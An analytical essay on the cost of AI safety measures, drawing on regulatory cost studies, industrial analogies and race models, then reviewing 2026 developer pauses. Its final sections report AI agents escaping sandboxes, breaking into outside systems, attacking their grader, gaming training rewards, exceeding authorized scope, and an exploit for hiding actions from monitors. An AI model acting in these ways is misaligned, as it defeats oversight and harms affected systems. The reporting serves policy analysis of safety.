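Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, argues that none of this proves regulators are biased. Suppose they forecast that four rules will cost $100 million each, and the actual costs are $60 million, $60 million, $60 million and $220 million. The forecasts are right on average, but three of the four are too high. Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost is also misleading. Suppose a rule is forecast to cost $100 million and is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million. The forecast is unbiased,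 but the ratio is either 2 or 0.67, which averages to 1.33.

Simpson instead fitted the equation

$$\text{forecast} = a + b \times \text{actual cost} + \text{error}$$

to 18 pairs of figures. He could not reject the hypothesis that $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, which he takes to mean no bias. With so few pairs, he could easily have missed a real one. The more usual test also puts actual cost on the left of the equation, because a good forecaster's errors are unrelated to the forecast but not to the outcome. His examples are more convincing than his test, and he himself thinks the bigger problem is that the forecasts are inaccurate in both directions.

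Other reviews found a smaller imbalance than Harrington and colleagues did. Simpson reports that the White House's budget office reviewed 40 rules in 2005 and found 16 overestimates, 12 underestimates and 12 roughly accurate forecasts. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, summarises 34 comparisons and finds a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. One large exception was a renewable fuel requirement. The price of the credits companies used to comply exceeded EPA's cost estimate by as much as 1,400% in 2013, partly because advanced biofuels took longer to develop than EPA had assumed.

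Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, reviewed 28 studies of 13 EPA rules and declined to draw a general conclusion about whether cost forecasts are too high or too low. They did find that companies complied with 10 of the 13 rules in ways EPA had not predicted.

So forecasters of the alignment tax should probably expect to get the method wrong, but they have only a weak reason to think their figure is too high. These studies also compare one forecast with one later result, so they don't show whether safety kept getting cheaper after companies started paying for it. Showing that requires following a single technology over time.

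### Sulphur dioxide scrubbers

A typical scrubber sprays a mixture of water and limestone through a power plant's exhaust gases to remove sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Edward Rubin and colleagues estimated in 2007 that the cost of building scrubbers fell by about 11% each time the total installed capacity doubled:

$$C_n = C_0 \times 0.89^n$$

Here $C_0$ is the starting cost and $n$ is the number of doublings. After three doublings, a scrubber costs about 70% as much as at the start. But costs rose before they fell, because the first commercial scrubbers worked badly and engineers had to add equipment to make them reliable. This rise and fall resembles the peak that Cotton-Barratt expects in AI's safety tax.

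Learning by doing and redesign also improved scrubbers' performance. According to Harrington and colleagues, forecasters assumed that a scrubber would remove 80–85% of the sulphur dioxide and work about 85% of the time. By the late 1990s, typical scrubbers removed about 95% and worked more than 95% of the time. If a plant keeps running while its scrubber is broken, the scrubber would remove about 70% of the plant's sulphur dioxide over a year under the older assumptions ($0.825 \times 0.85$) and about 90% under the later figures. At the same annual cost, each ton removed would be 22% cheaper.

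A 1990 law capped total sulphur dioxide emissions and let power companies trade permits, so each could choose its own way to comply. Many found that switching to low-sulphur coal was cheaper than installing a scrubber. Engineers had expected older boilers to burn a mix with only 5% low-sulphur coal, but with minor modifications some could burn 40%. Competition among railways also made this coal cheaper to transport. Before the law passed, industry estimates of the cost of cutting emissions had run as high as $1,500 a ton, but permits sold for about $75 a ton in 1997 and $150 in early 1999.

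The permit price overstates the saving because it reflects the cost of removing one more ton, not the average cost per ton. Railway deregulation and other changes would have removed about two million tons even without the law. Fraas and colleagues cite estimates that companies spent $700–900 million a year in 1995 and 1996, within EPA's forecast of $700 million to $1.5 billion. Over the longer run, the cost per ton was probably lower than EPA had expected. Morgenstern describes a study in which almost a quarter of the generating units didn't use the cheapest way to comply in 2002, partly because state politics and regulation favoured installing scrubbers.

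### Car safety equipment

Much of the cost of a car safety device comes from designing and testing it, which a manufacturer does once per design. If that work costs $50 million, it adds $500 to each car when the manufacturer sells 100,000 cars with the device, but $5 when it sells 10 million. A rule that requires the device in every car lowers the cost per car by spreading this expense over all the cars the manufacturer sells.

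Safety features also cost less when components get cheaper or when the product already has some of them. In 2010 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which writes American car safety rules, estimated that a rear-view camera with its own screen would add $159–203 to the cost of a car. By the final rule in 2014, its estimate had fallen to $132–142, or about $45 for a car that already had a screen for maps and music. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, shares sensors and valves with antilock brakes. In 2007 the agency estimated that it would cost $111 for a car that already had antilock brakes and $479 for a car that didn't. Anthropic likewise reduced the computation its classifiers needed by using calculations that the main model was already doing.

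These are the regulator's estimates, and its forecasts have also been too low. Harrington and colleagues note that the third brake light, mounted high at the back of the car, cost about twice what the agency had predicted. On car emissions, by contrast, Simpson cites a comparison of 17 fuel and emission rules in which most raised prices by less than EPA had forecast. Some of the emissions equipment also benefited car owners. Computerised fuel injection saved fuel and reduced maintenance, a negative tax that offset part of its cost.

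The total cost of a car's safety devices can rise even as each device gets cheaper. If three devices cost $200 each, and regulators later require six at $120 each, the total goes from $600 to $720. The alignment tax could rise in the same way if developers keep adding safeguards as models become more capable.

### Encryption of web traffic

Encrypting a website's traffic prevents third parties from reading or changing what the site and its visitors send each other. In the 1990s and early 2000s, many sites encrypted only their login and payment pages, because encryption used a lot of computing power and delayed each new connection. Site owners also had to buy a certificate proving that they controlled their web address, often for tens or hundreds of dollars a year.

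Encrypting web traffic came to require less processing power, money, paperwork and waiting. Google encrypted all Gmail traffic by default in January 2010, and its engineer Adam Langley reported that this took no additional machines and less than 1% of the processing power of the servers involved. Faster processors and better software had sped up the calculations, and chip makers then began building common encryption steps into the hardware. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service, started issuing free certificates in 2015 and automated the paperwork. In 2018, engineers redesigned the encryption protocol so that a new connection needed one exchange of messages before sending data instead of two. This saves the time a message takes to reach the site and return, which might be a tenth of a second.

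Web encryption became cheap without a law requiring every site to use it. Browser makers pushed sites to adopt it, and from 2018 Google's Chrome labelled unencrypted sites "not secure". By then, sites gave up almost nothing by switching. The technical problem was also unusually well defined. Cryptographers could state exactly what an eavesdropper must not be able to do, and thousands of experts could try to break each design.

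### Nuclear power plants

In 1999 Harrington and colleagues noted that if new technology so often makes regulation cheaper than expected, large public projects should also cost less than expected, but they usually go over budget. One explanation they cite is that planners choose the components with the lowest estimates, and those estimates are the most likely to be too low. Suppose three alignment methods would each cost $10 million, and researchers estimate $7 million, $10 million and $13 million. The developer picks the first and goes $3 million over budget, even though the estimates are right on average.

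The cost of building nuclear power plants can keep rising for a long time. In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published inflation-adjusted construction costs, excluding interest, for 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose rapidly in the United States and more slowly in several other countries, including France. Costs fell in South Korea, which repeatedly built similar reactors. The researchers concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive.

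French experience helps explain the difference. Using accounts that the French government's auditors released in 2012, Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque found that earlier research had exaggerated the increase in costs. Moving to larger reactors raised costs, but builders became more efficient when they repeated the same type and size, though they kept losing some of that benefit by changing the design.

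People who blame safety rules can point out that American regulators changed their requirements while plants were under construction, especially after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Builders had to redesign parts of a plant and sometimes replace finished work. The delays also added interest costs. A company that has borrowed $4 billion at 8% interest owes another $320 million for each extra year before the plant opens.

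Others blame poor management and falling productivity. In a 2020 study of American plants, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors, such as supervising workers, rather than reactor hardware. They also found that the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of the increase.

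That doesn't show how much the rules contributed, because the two causes overlap. A plant may need more supervisors because inspectors demand more records or because the builder organises the work badly, and the accounts don't distinguish between the two. Safety rules clearly raised the cost of American plants, but South Korea's experience suggests that a country can build reactors under modern safety rules without each one costing more than the last.

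### What made safety cheaper, and whether it applies to AI

Costs fell most easily when engineers had a clear target. A plastics company could measure the air in its plant and stop spending once vinyl chloride was below 1 part per million, but American nuclear builders often had to meet requirements that had changed since they started. Some targets in AI are clear enough. Anthropic can count how many dangerous answers get past its classifiers, so it could check that the cheaper version still worked. Nobody has a comparable way to measure whether a model has the right goals, because a model can pass an alignment test without having them.

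Rules that bound all competitors often helped, because companies could invest in safety without losing customers to rivals that didn't, and equipment makers knew they would have buyers. No law yet binds every leading AI developer this way. But web encryption became cheap without such a law, and American textile mills cut their dust while competing with foreign mills that OSHA couldn't regulate. In both cases, the safe option was either almost free or better for other reasons. A binding rule therefore seems most important for safeguards that are still expensive and that customers don't notice, which probably describes many protections against misaligned goals.

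AI looks strongest on repeated production. Companies run the same model for a huge number of requests, so even a small saving on each check pays for a lot of engineering. They also train new models every few months, whereas a power company might build a few reactors in a generation. It is still unclear whether successive models are similar enough for safety methods to carry over. If they are, developers will learn as South Korea's reactor builders did. Developers will be closer to the French builders who switched to a larger design if each new model reasons in a new way. The fixes that Chen and colleagues' automated researchers found also worked on somewhat larger models, which is modest evidence that methods carry over.

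The most disputed condition is that people can see failures and survive them. When a scrubber breaks, instruments show more sulphur dioxide in the chimney and engineers repair it, so they soon learn which parts they need and which they can simplify. Serious nuclear accidents are rare and do great damage, so a builder can't find the unnecessary safety systems by removing them one at a time. Today's AI models fail often and mostly without disaster, and developers learn from each jailbreak and each harmless request that a model refuses. But if Yudkowsky is right that many of the worst failures will appear only in systems too dangerous to allow a second try, developers can't use those failures to learn which safeguards they could make cheaper. Anthropic could replace a large classifier with a smaller one because it could attack both and compare the results. A developer that can't tell whether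 a cheaper check still catches deception has to keep using the expensive one or risk missing deception.

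## What do economic models say about when rivals pay?

A developer that keeps an expensive safeguard has less to spend on getting ahead of its rivals. Economists have modelled how much of this disadvantage a competitor will accept, and a model with only two companies is enough to show the basic logic.

Suppose two developers with equal budgets compete for a single prize, such as leadership of the AI market, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending on speed. If both spend everything on speed, each wins half the time. If one then moves 10% of its budget to safety, its chance falls to $0.9/1.9$, or 47.4%. If it moves half, its chance falls to $0.5/1.5$, or 33.3%.

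Let $s$ be the share it spends on safety, $V$ the value of the prize, $L$ the developer's own loss if there is a disaster, and $\Delta$ the amount by which its safety spending lowers the probability of disaster. The developer gains from paying only if

$$L\,\Delta > V\left(\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1-s}{2-s}\right)$$

With a prize of $100 billion, spending 10% on safety costs the developer $2.6 billion in expected winnings. If the spending lowers the risk of disaster by one percentage point, the developer's own loss from a disaster would have to exceed $263 billion to justify it. A company that stands to lose $200 billion gains only $2 billion from the lower risk, so it doesn't spend the money. The disaster might also cost the rest of the world $10 trillion, which would make the same reduction worth $100 billion to everyone else, but the company doesn't take that harm into account.

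If both developers spent 10% on safety, each would again win half the time. But either could then raise its chance of winning to 52.6% by secretly dropping its safety work, so each needs some assurance that the other is still spending the 10%.

Under the proportional rule, a small disadvantage in speed also lowers the odds of winning only slightly. If the odds depended on the tenth power of spending, a small advantage in speed would matter much more, and the developer that spent 10% on safety would win only 26% of the time. The same alignment tax would then cost it $24 billion instead of $2.6 billion. So the size of the tax isn't enough to predict whether a developer will pay it.

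### How hostile and well informed the rivals are

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race between $n$ teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Given the safety levels the teams choose, this is always the most capable team. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

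A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ measures enmity. At $e=0$ the team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of a rival is worth $se$ to it. But it would have won anyway in $1/n$ of cases, and in those it has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster. At the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its own choice alone, the two effects balance:

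$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or $s=1$ if the formula gives more than 1. With $\mu=1$ and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2 and face an 80% chance. If the two teams have only half as much enmity, they take every precaution.

Full safety lowers a team's score by one point, so $1/\mu$ is in effect the alignment tax as a fraction of the range of the teams' capabilities. By the formula, teams choose full safety when this fraction is at most $1/(en)$, which is a half for two hostile teams and a fifth for five.

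Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can take more risks when they know more. With two hostile teams and $\mu=2$, their equations give no risk of disaster if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that learns it is weak has little chance of winning safely, so it takes more risk. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

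In the model, each team chooses once and cannot respond as the race develops, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster affects all the firms equally. A company that expected to be sued or closed down after causing one would have an extra reason for caution, which the model leaves out.

### Does another competitor make the race more dangerous?

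Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more rivals mean less safety. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

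They also find that a firm that achieves AGI can expect to benefit only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, even the winner expects to lose on average, yet firms still race. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that they race because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose five equal firms race for a prize of 100, a catastrophe would cost every firm 400, and there is a 30% chance of one. The winner can expect

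$$0.7 \times 100 - 0.3 \times 400 = -50$$

so all five would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out alone still faces most of the danger and gives up a one-in-five chance of the prize, worth 14. It gains by leaving only if its departure reduces the chance of catastrophe to less than 26.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a company's leaders could sincerely warn about a technology and continue to build it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

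One of the three economists had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors, so the result is less secure than it looks. In a model by Polborn (2025), players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it exceeds an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are two competitors, but adding more makes the players less reckless. The effect of another firm therefore depends on how firms get ahead and what triggers the disaster.

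Armstrong and colleagues found an exception too. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At $e=0.5$ and $\mu=5$, their formula gives a 3% chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3% with five. At $\mu=1$, where skill matters less relative to skimping on safety, going from two teams to five raises the chance from 56% to 72%.

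Most of these models suggest that going from one developer to two is dangerous when safety is expensive. They give much weaker reason to think that five developers are worse than four.

### Does one careful developer slow the others?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. They also suggest that a cautious public project could make private firms more careful.

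The small race suggests this effect may be weak. When a rival puts 10% of its budget into safety, the other developer's gain from a little more speed falls by only 0.3%. When the rival puts in half of its budget, the gain falls by 11%.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that rivals may even speed up. Each of $N$ labs chooses how much of its computing to spend on capability research. The winner receives a prize $\Pi$, and every lab that survives keeps a business worth $B$. If one lab slows slightly, the others slow too when

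$$\frac{\Pi}{B} > N(N-2)$$

and speed up when the ratio is smaller. With three labs, the prize has to be worth more than three times the business that each lab keeps anyway. Gan's main example uses a ratio of exactly three, so the rivals don't respond to a small change at all. A larger reduction does slow them, but only part of the way.

A rule that binds every lab has a much larger effect. Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must lower cumulative hazard, roughly the total danger over time, before a lab accepts the delay. When three labs are racing, each requires a reduction of 0.083. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough, because no lab loses its place by waiting and the rule takes account of the danger to all three. The labs would spend 69 months on the most dangerous period of AI development instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75%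 to 6%.

Gan assumes that labs put half of their computing into capability research, then calculates how strongly the prize must reward speed to explain that share, so these figures don't show that real labs race for the prize. The common rule is also extreme, since it cuts the share to 0.06%. If the rule could delay AI by at most a year, the share would be 7.7% and the probability of catastrophe 47%.

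Labs would also slow to the common pace if all of them published their capability findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead. This is compatible with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous, because the teams in their model learn how strong a rival is but can't use its work.

### Changing the price of computing

Governments and cloud companies could try to influence the race through the price of computing. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, each developer buys computing and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of total performance, much as in the small race, and a disaster costs everyone the prize and imposes a further loss. Performance $p$ and safety $s$ follow

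$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}$$

Here $X_p$ and $X_s$ are the amounts of computing used for performance and safety, and $A$ and $B$ measure how productive the developer is at each. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how quickly results improve with more computing. A higher $\theta$ means better-performing systems are harder to make safe. The variable $s$ is the odds against the developer causing a disaster, so $s=9$ means a 90% chance that it won't cause one.

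If computing becomes cheaper and a developer doubles both kinds of spending, $s$ is multiplied by $2^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$. With $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, a developer's 90% chance of avoiding disaster falls to 86% if $\theta=2$ and rises to 93% if $\theta=0$. Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold, $\theta = \alpha/\beta$, when two identical developers respond to each other, and more expensive computing makes them safer only if $\theta$ is above it.

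They treat a high $\theta$ as a large safety tax, but $\theta$ is closer to the slope of Cotton-Barratt's safety tax function. Even when $\theta$ is zero, a developer gives up performance whenever it moves computing power into safety.

Giving only one developer cheaper computing can backfire, because a modest discount may lead its rival to cut corners on safety to keep up. With a big enough discount, the rival can barely compete, so the favoured developer can be very safe without falling behind. This result assumes that better performance doesn't make the prize more valuable. If it does, a dominant developer still has a reason to hurry.

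Subsidising the more careful developer is not reliably safer either. If it is only slightly more careful, the discount may push its rival to take risks that outweigh the extra caution. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer for many parameter combinations but did not prove them, so there may be exceptions. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary by one of them, concludes that changing prices alone isn't especially promising and suggests that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

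In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI. It also reduces the risk if there are few enough firms that AGI is worth achieving, but increases the risk if there are more. A government deciding whether to restrict computing would therefore want to know how many serious competitors there are and how quickly safety gets harder, but it can't get either figure from the models.

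### Should customers or capability research give up the computing?

In Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a regulator controls a single lab and decides where extra computing for safety should come from. The lab starts with 50% of its computing in capability research, 45% serving customers and 5% in safety research. At that pace it takes 18 months to go from AI that automates the engineering of machine learning systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. During those months, people could permanently lose control of AI. The danger at any moment is

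$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}$$

where $F$ is capability and $\dot{F}$ is how fast it is rising. The term $h$ is the danger of having a system at that level, and $k\dot{F}$ is the danger of training a stronger one. Safety knowledge, $S$, reduces both, and knowledge gained early keeps reducing the danger at every later level.

If the lab diverts the computing from customers, they get less service but capability advances on schedule. If it diverts the computing from capability research, it incurs a delay tax. Safety researchers then have more time before each new level of capability, but the lab also spends longer with each dangerous system, and customers wait longer for better ones.

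The regulator in Gan's model lets customers lose 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the lab moves a constant share of computing from customers to safety, safety's share rises to 14.8% and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. The probability falls to 51% if the lab instead does most of the extra safety work at the start, when computing is less valuable to customers and nearly all of the danger lies ahead. On the best schedule Gan tested, safety gets over a third of the computing at first and is back to 5% by the middle of the capability scale.

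When the starting probability is 25%, the same approach reduces it to 14%. This is really the same result, because probability $P$ and cumulative hazard $H$ are related by

$$P = 1 - e^{-H}$$

The policy roughly halves the hazard $H$ in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 when the probability falls from 75% to 51%, and from 0.29 to 0.15 when it falls from 25% to 14%. The remaining probability depends on the starting figure, and the model can't establish which one is right. Gan took 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose 25% as a lower alternative.

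The halving also depends on a judgement about how productive safety research is. In the same worked example, strict safety regulation reduces the probability from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match, so a year of safety work at the original 5% share removes about 64% of the danger at every later level. If real safety research achieves much less, customers could make the same sacrifice for a much smaller benefit.

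Whether the computing for safety should come from customers alone depends mostly on how much they can use once the lab finishes its capability research. If they can use all the computing this frees, their share rises to 95%, so they lose a lot from any delay in finishing, and the computing for safety should come from their current share. If they can't use more than their original 45%, they lose less from a delay, and capability research should give up some computing too. The dividing line is a later customer share of 63.5%. But at this budget the choice hardly affects safety, since the best schedule that also cuts research improves the final probability by less than one percentage point.

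The dividing line also depends heavily on the model's assumptions. If the value of additional service to customers falls very quickly, the line rises to 240%, so capability research is always the better source. If each unit of service is worth as much as the last, the line falls to 36.5%, and customers should give up service even if they can't use the freed computing.

The lab's starting allocation also matters. If capability research already uses more than 64% of the computing, it is the cheaper source however much customers could use later. Gan cites accounts in which Anthropic spent at least 73% of its computing budget on things other than paying customers in the first half of 2026. But that figure includes free users and internal use, so capability research's share could be above or below 64%.

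The lab in this model has no goals of its own, and a 12-month limit on delays represents its rivals. A regulator that fixed only the share for safety might get a much worse result. In Gan's racing model, when a rule requires three labs to put 25% of their computing into safety, they raise capability research from 50% to 75% and leave nothing for customers. The probability of catastrophe falls only to 54%, even though safety's share is five times as large. Real labs would be less extreme because they need income from customers, which the racing model leaves out. But they would still have a reason to protect the research that keeps them ahead, so the regulator would have to limit that research as well.

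## Have developers paid when safety was costly?

In the race models, a developer with close rivals gives up little speed for safety unless the others do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work several times in 2026 without any binding agreement, but this is weak evidence against the models because most of the delays were short and several followed public incidents.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to hack the software grading them. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, which had played no part in the attack, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines that level and sets out which safeguards a dangerous capability requires.

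OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives these two events as the reasons for slowing down. Right after the attack, the company stopped using its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and product work continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August under new security requirements, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

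About three weeks after that restart, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, resuming both on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environment. They found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses and found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

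So the August pause ended before the training environment was secure. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the September pause did too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

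In late September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The reported reason was a test result, not an attack on anyone. But OpenAI also had some commercial reason to hold the model back, since an agent that exceeds its instructions is a poor product.

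### Anthropic's pauses

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic investigated its own evaluations. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported a further incident on 4 August.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused external hacking evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. Both had resumed by the end of August. The company also paused for several weeks its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are the tasks a model practises on. Most of this training had also resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still on hold pending a manual review or a better monitor.

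The same post describes costs Anthropic accepted before July. In February, staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards, and they threw away three days of training. By spring, faulty training environments were appearing faster than staff could fix them, so in April the company froze all changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

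Anthropic gave this account in August, when it had a reason to show it had been careful. A developer who ignored alignment would still have fixed many of the broken tasks, because they teach a model the wrong thing.

In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted stronger security and better alignment first, and said no security incident had prompted the decision. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued, dozens of engineers had moved from capability work to safety and security teams, and more than 100 other employees were making a similar move.

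| When in 2026 | What stopped | For how long | Upper estimate of the loss, in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discarded part of a training run | 3 days | 0.1 |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training environments | About a month | 1.2 |
| Before 18 August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 2 weeks | 0.6 |
| August | Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Unknown |
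| September | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | 0.5 |
| November | Anthropic postponed pretraining | At least 6 weeks | 1.7 or more |

### What the delays cost

The last column assumes that each delay stopped all progress, which has recently been about 15 points a year on Epoch's index, but none of them did. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week pretraining delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Two or three days of progress is about 0.1 points, compared with 1.7 for the full six weeks.

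OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed down around the same time in the summer, so neither fell as far behind the other as it would have by pausing alone.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from after Anthropic's stock market listing, quotes Amodei as writing on X that Anthropic held back its finished model Mythos from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Four months of progress is about 5 index points. Anthropic's customers went without the model during that time, but a company can still use an unreleased model in its own research. If Amodei's account is right, this was a larger sacrifice than any of the training pauses, and it began months before the summer's incidents became public.

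What OpenAI spent on investigating the Hugging Face attack looks small by comparison. Experts told Fortune that the computing probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The new monitoring is a more lasting expense. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, though this varies widely by type of work. If the monitored work made up a quarter of a company's computing, the monitoring would add about 5% to the total.

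That 20% is far above the 1% or less that Anthropic's newest classifiers probably add, even though both systems start with a lightweight check of the model's internal activity. OpenAI's monitoring task is harder because it involves searching long sequences of actions for data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

Some of this spending is not part of the alignment tax. A developer that cared nothing about alignment would still protect its model from thieves, since a stolen model helps its rivals. Anthropic used part of its six-week delay for this kind of protection.

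### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company will use as its models become more dangerous. In it, Anthropic had promised to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. The company withdrew that promise in February 2026 with version 3.0, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old promise was conditional too, because the policy had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

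Other companies have similar clauses. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the decision publicly, and would keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that whether it adopts its measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

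The race models would lead us to expect these clauses. The clauses also make the promises less useful for slowing other developers down. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals respond to a firm that can convincingly commit to caution, but a promise that lapses when the race gets close is not a very convincing commitment.

Still, Anthropic paused some of its training within six months of dropping the pledge, so the written policies are a poor guide to what companies will do. Each company that paused decided for itself when to stop and when it had done enough to restart. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

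### Proposals to slow down together

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He called this pacing, and said it meant deliberately running frontier AI research below its maximum speed, not halting training. He had been persuaded because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and because a more capable swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet's computing.

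Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed on its own only to giving evaluators access, the step that slows a company down least. Amodei thought coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is close to the effect of a common rule in Gan's racing model.

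*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has delivered the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would take in evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed Amodei, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

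On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes described it as a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could do all of that without delaying a model, so signing it is weak evidence of how much delay the companies would accept.

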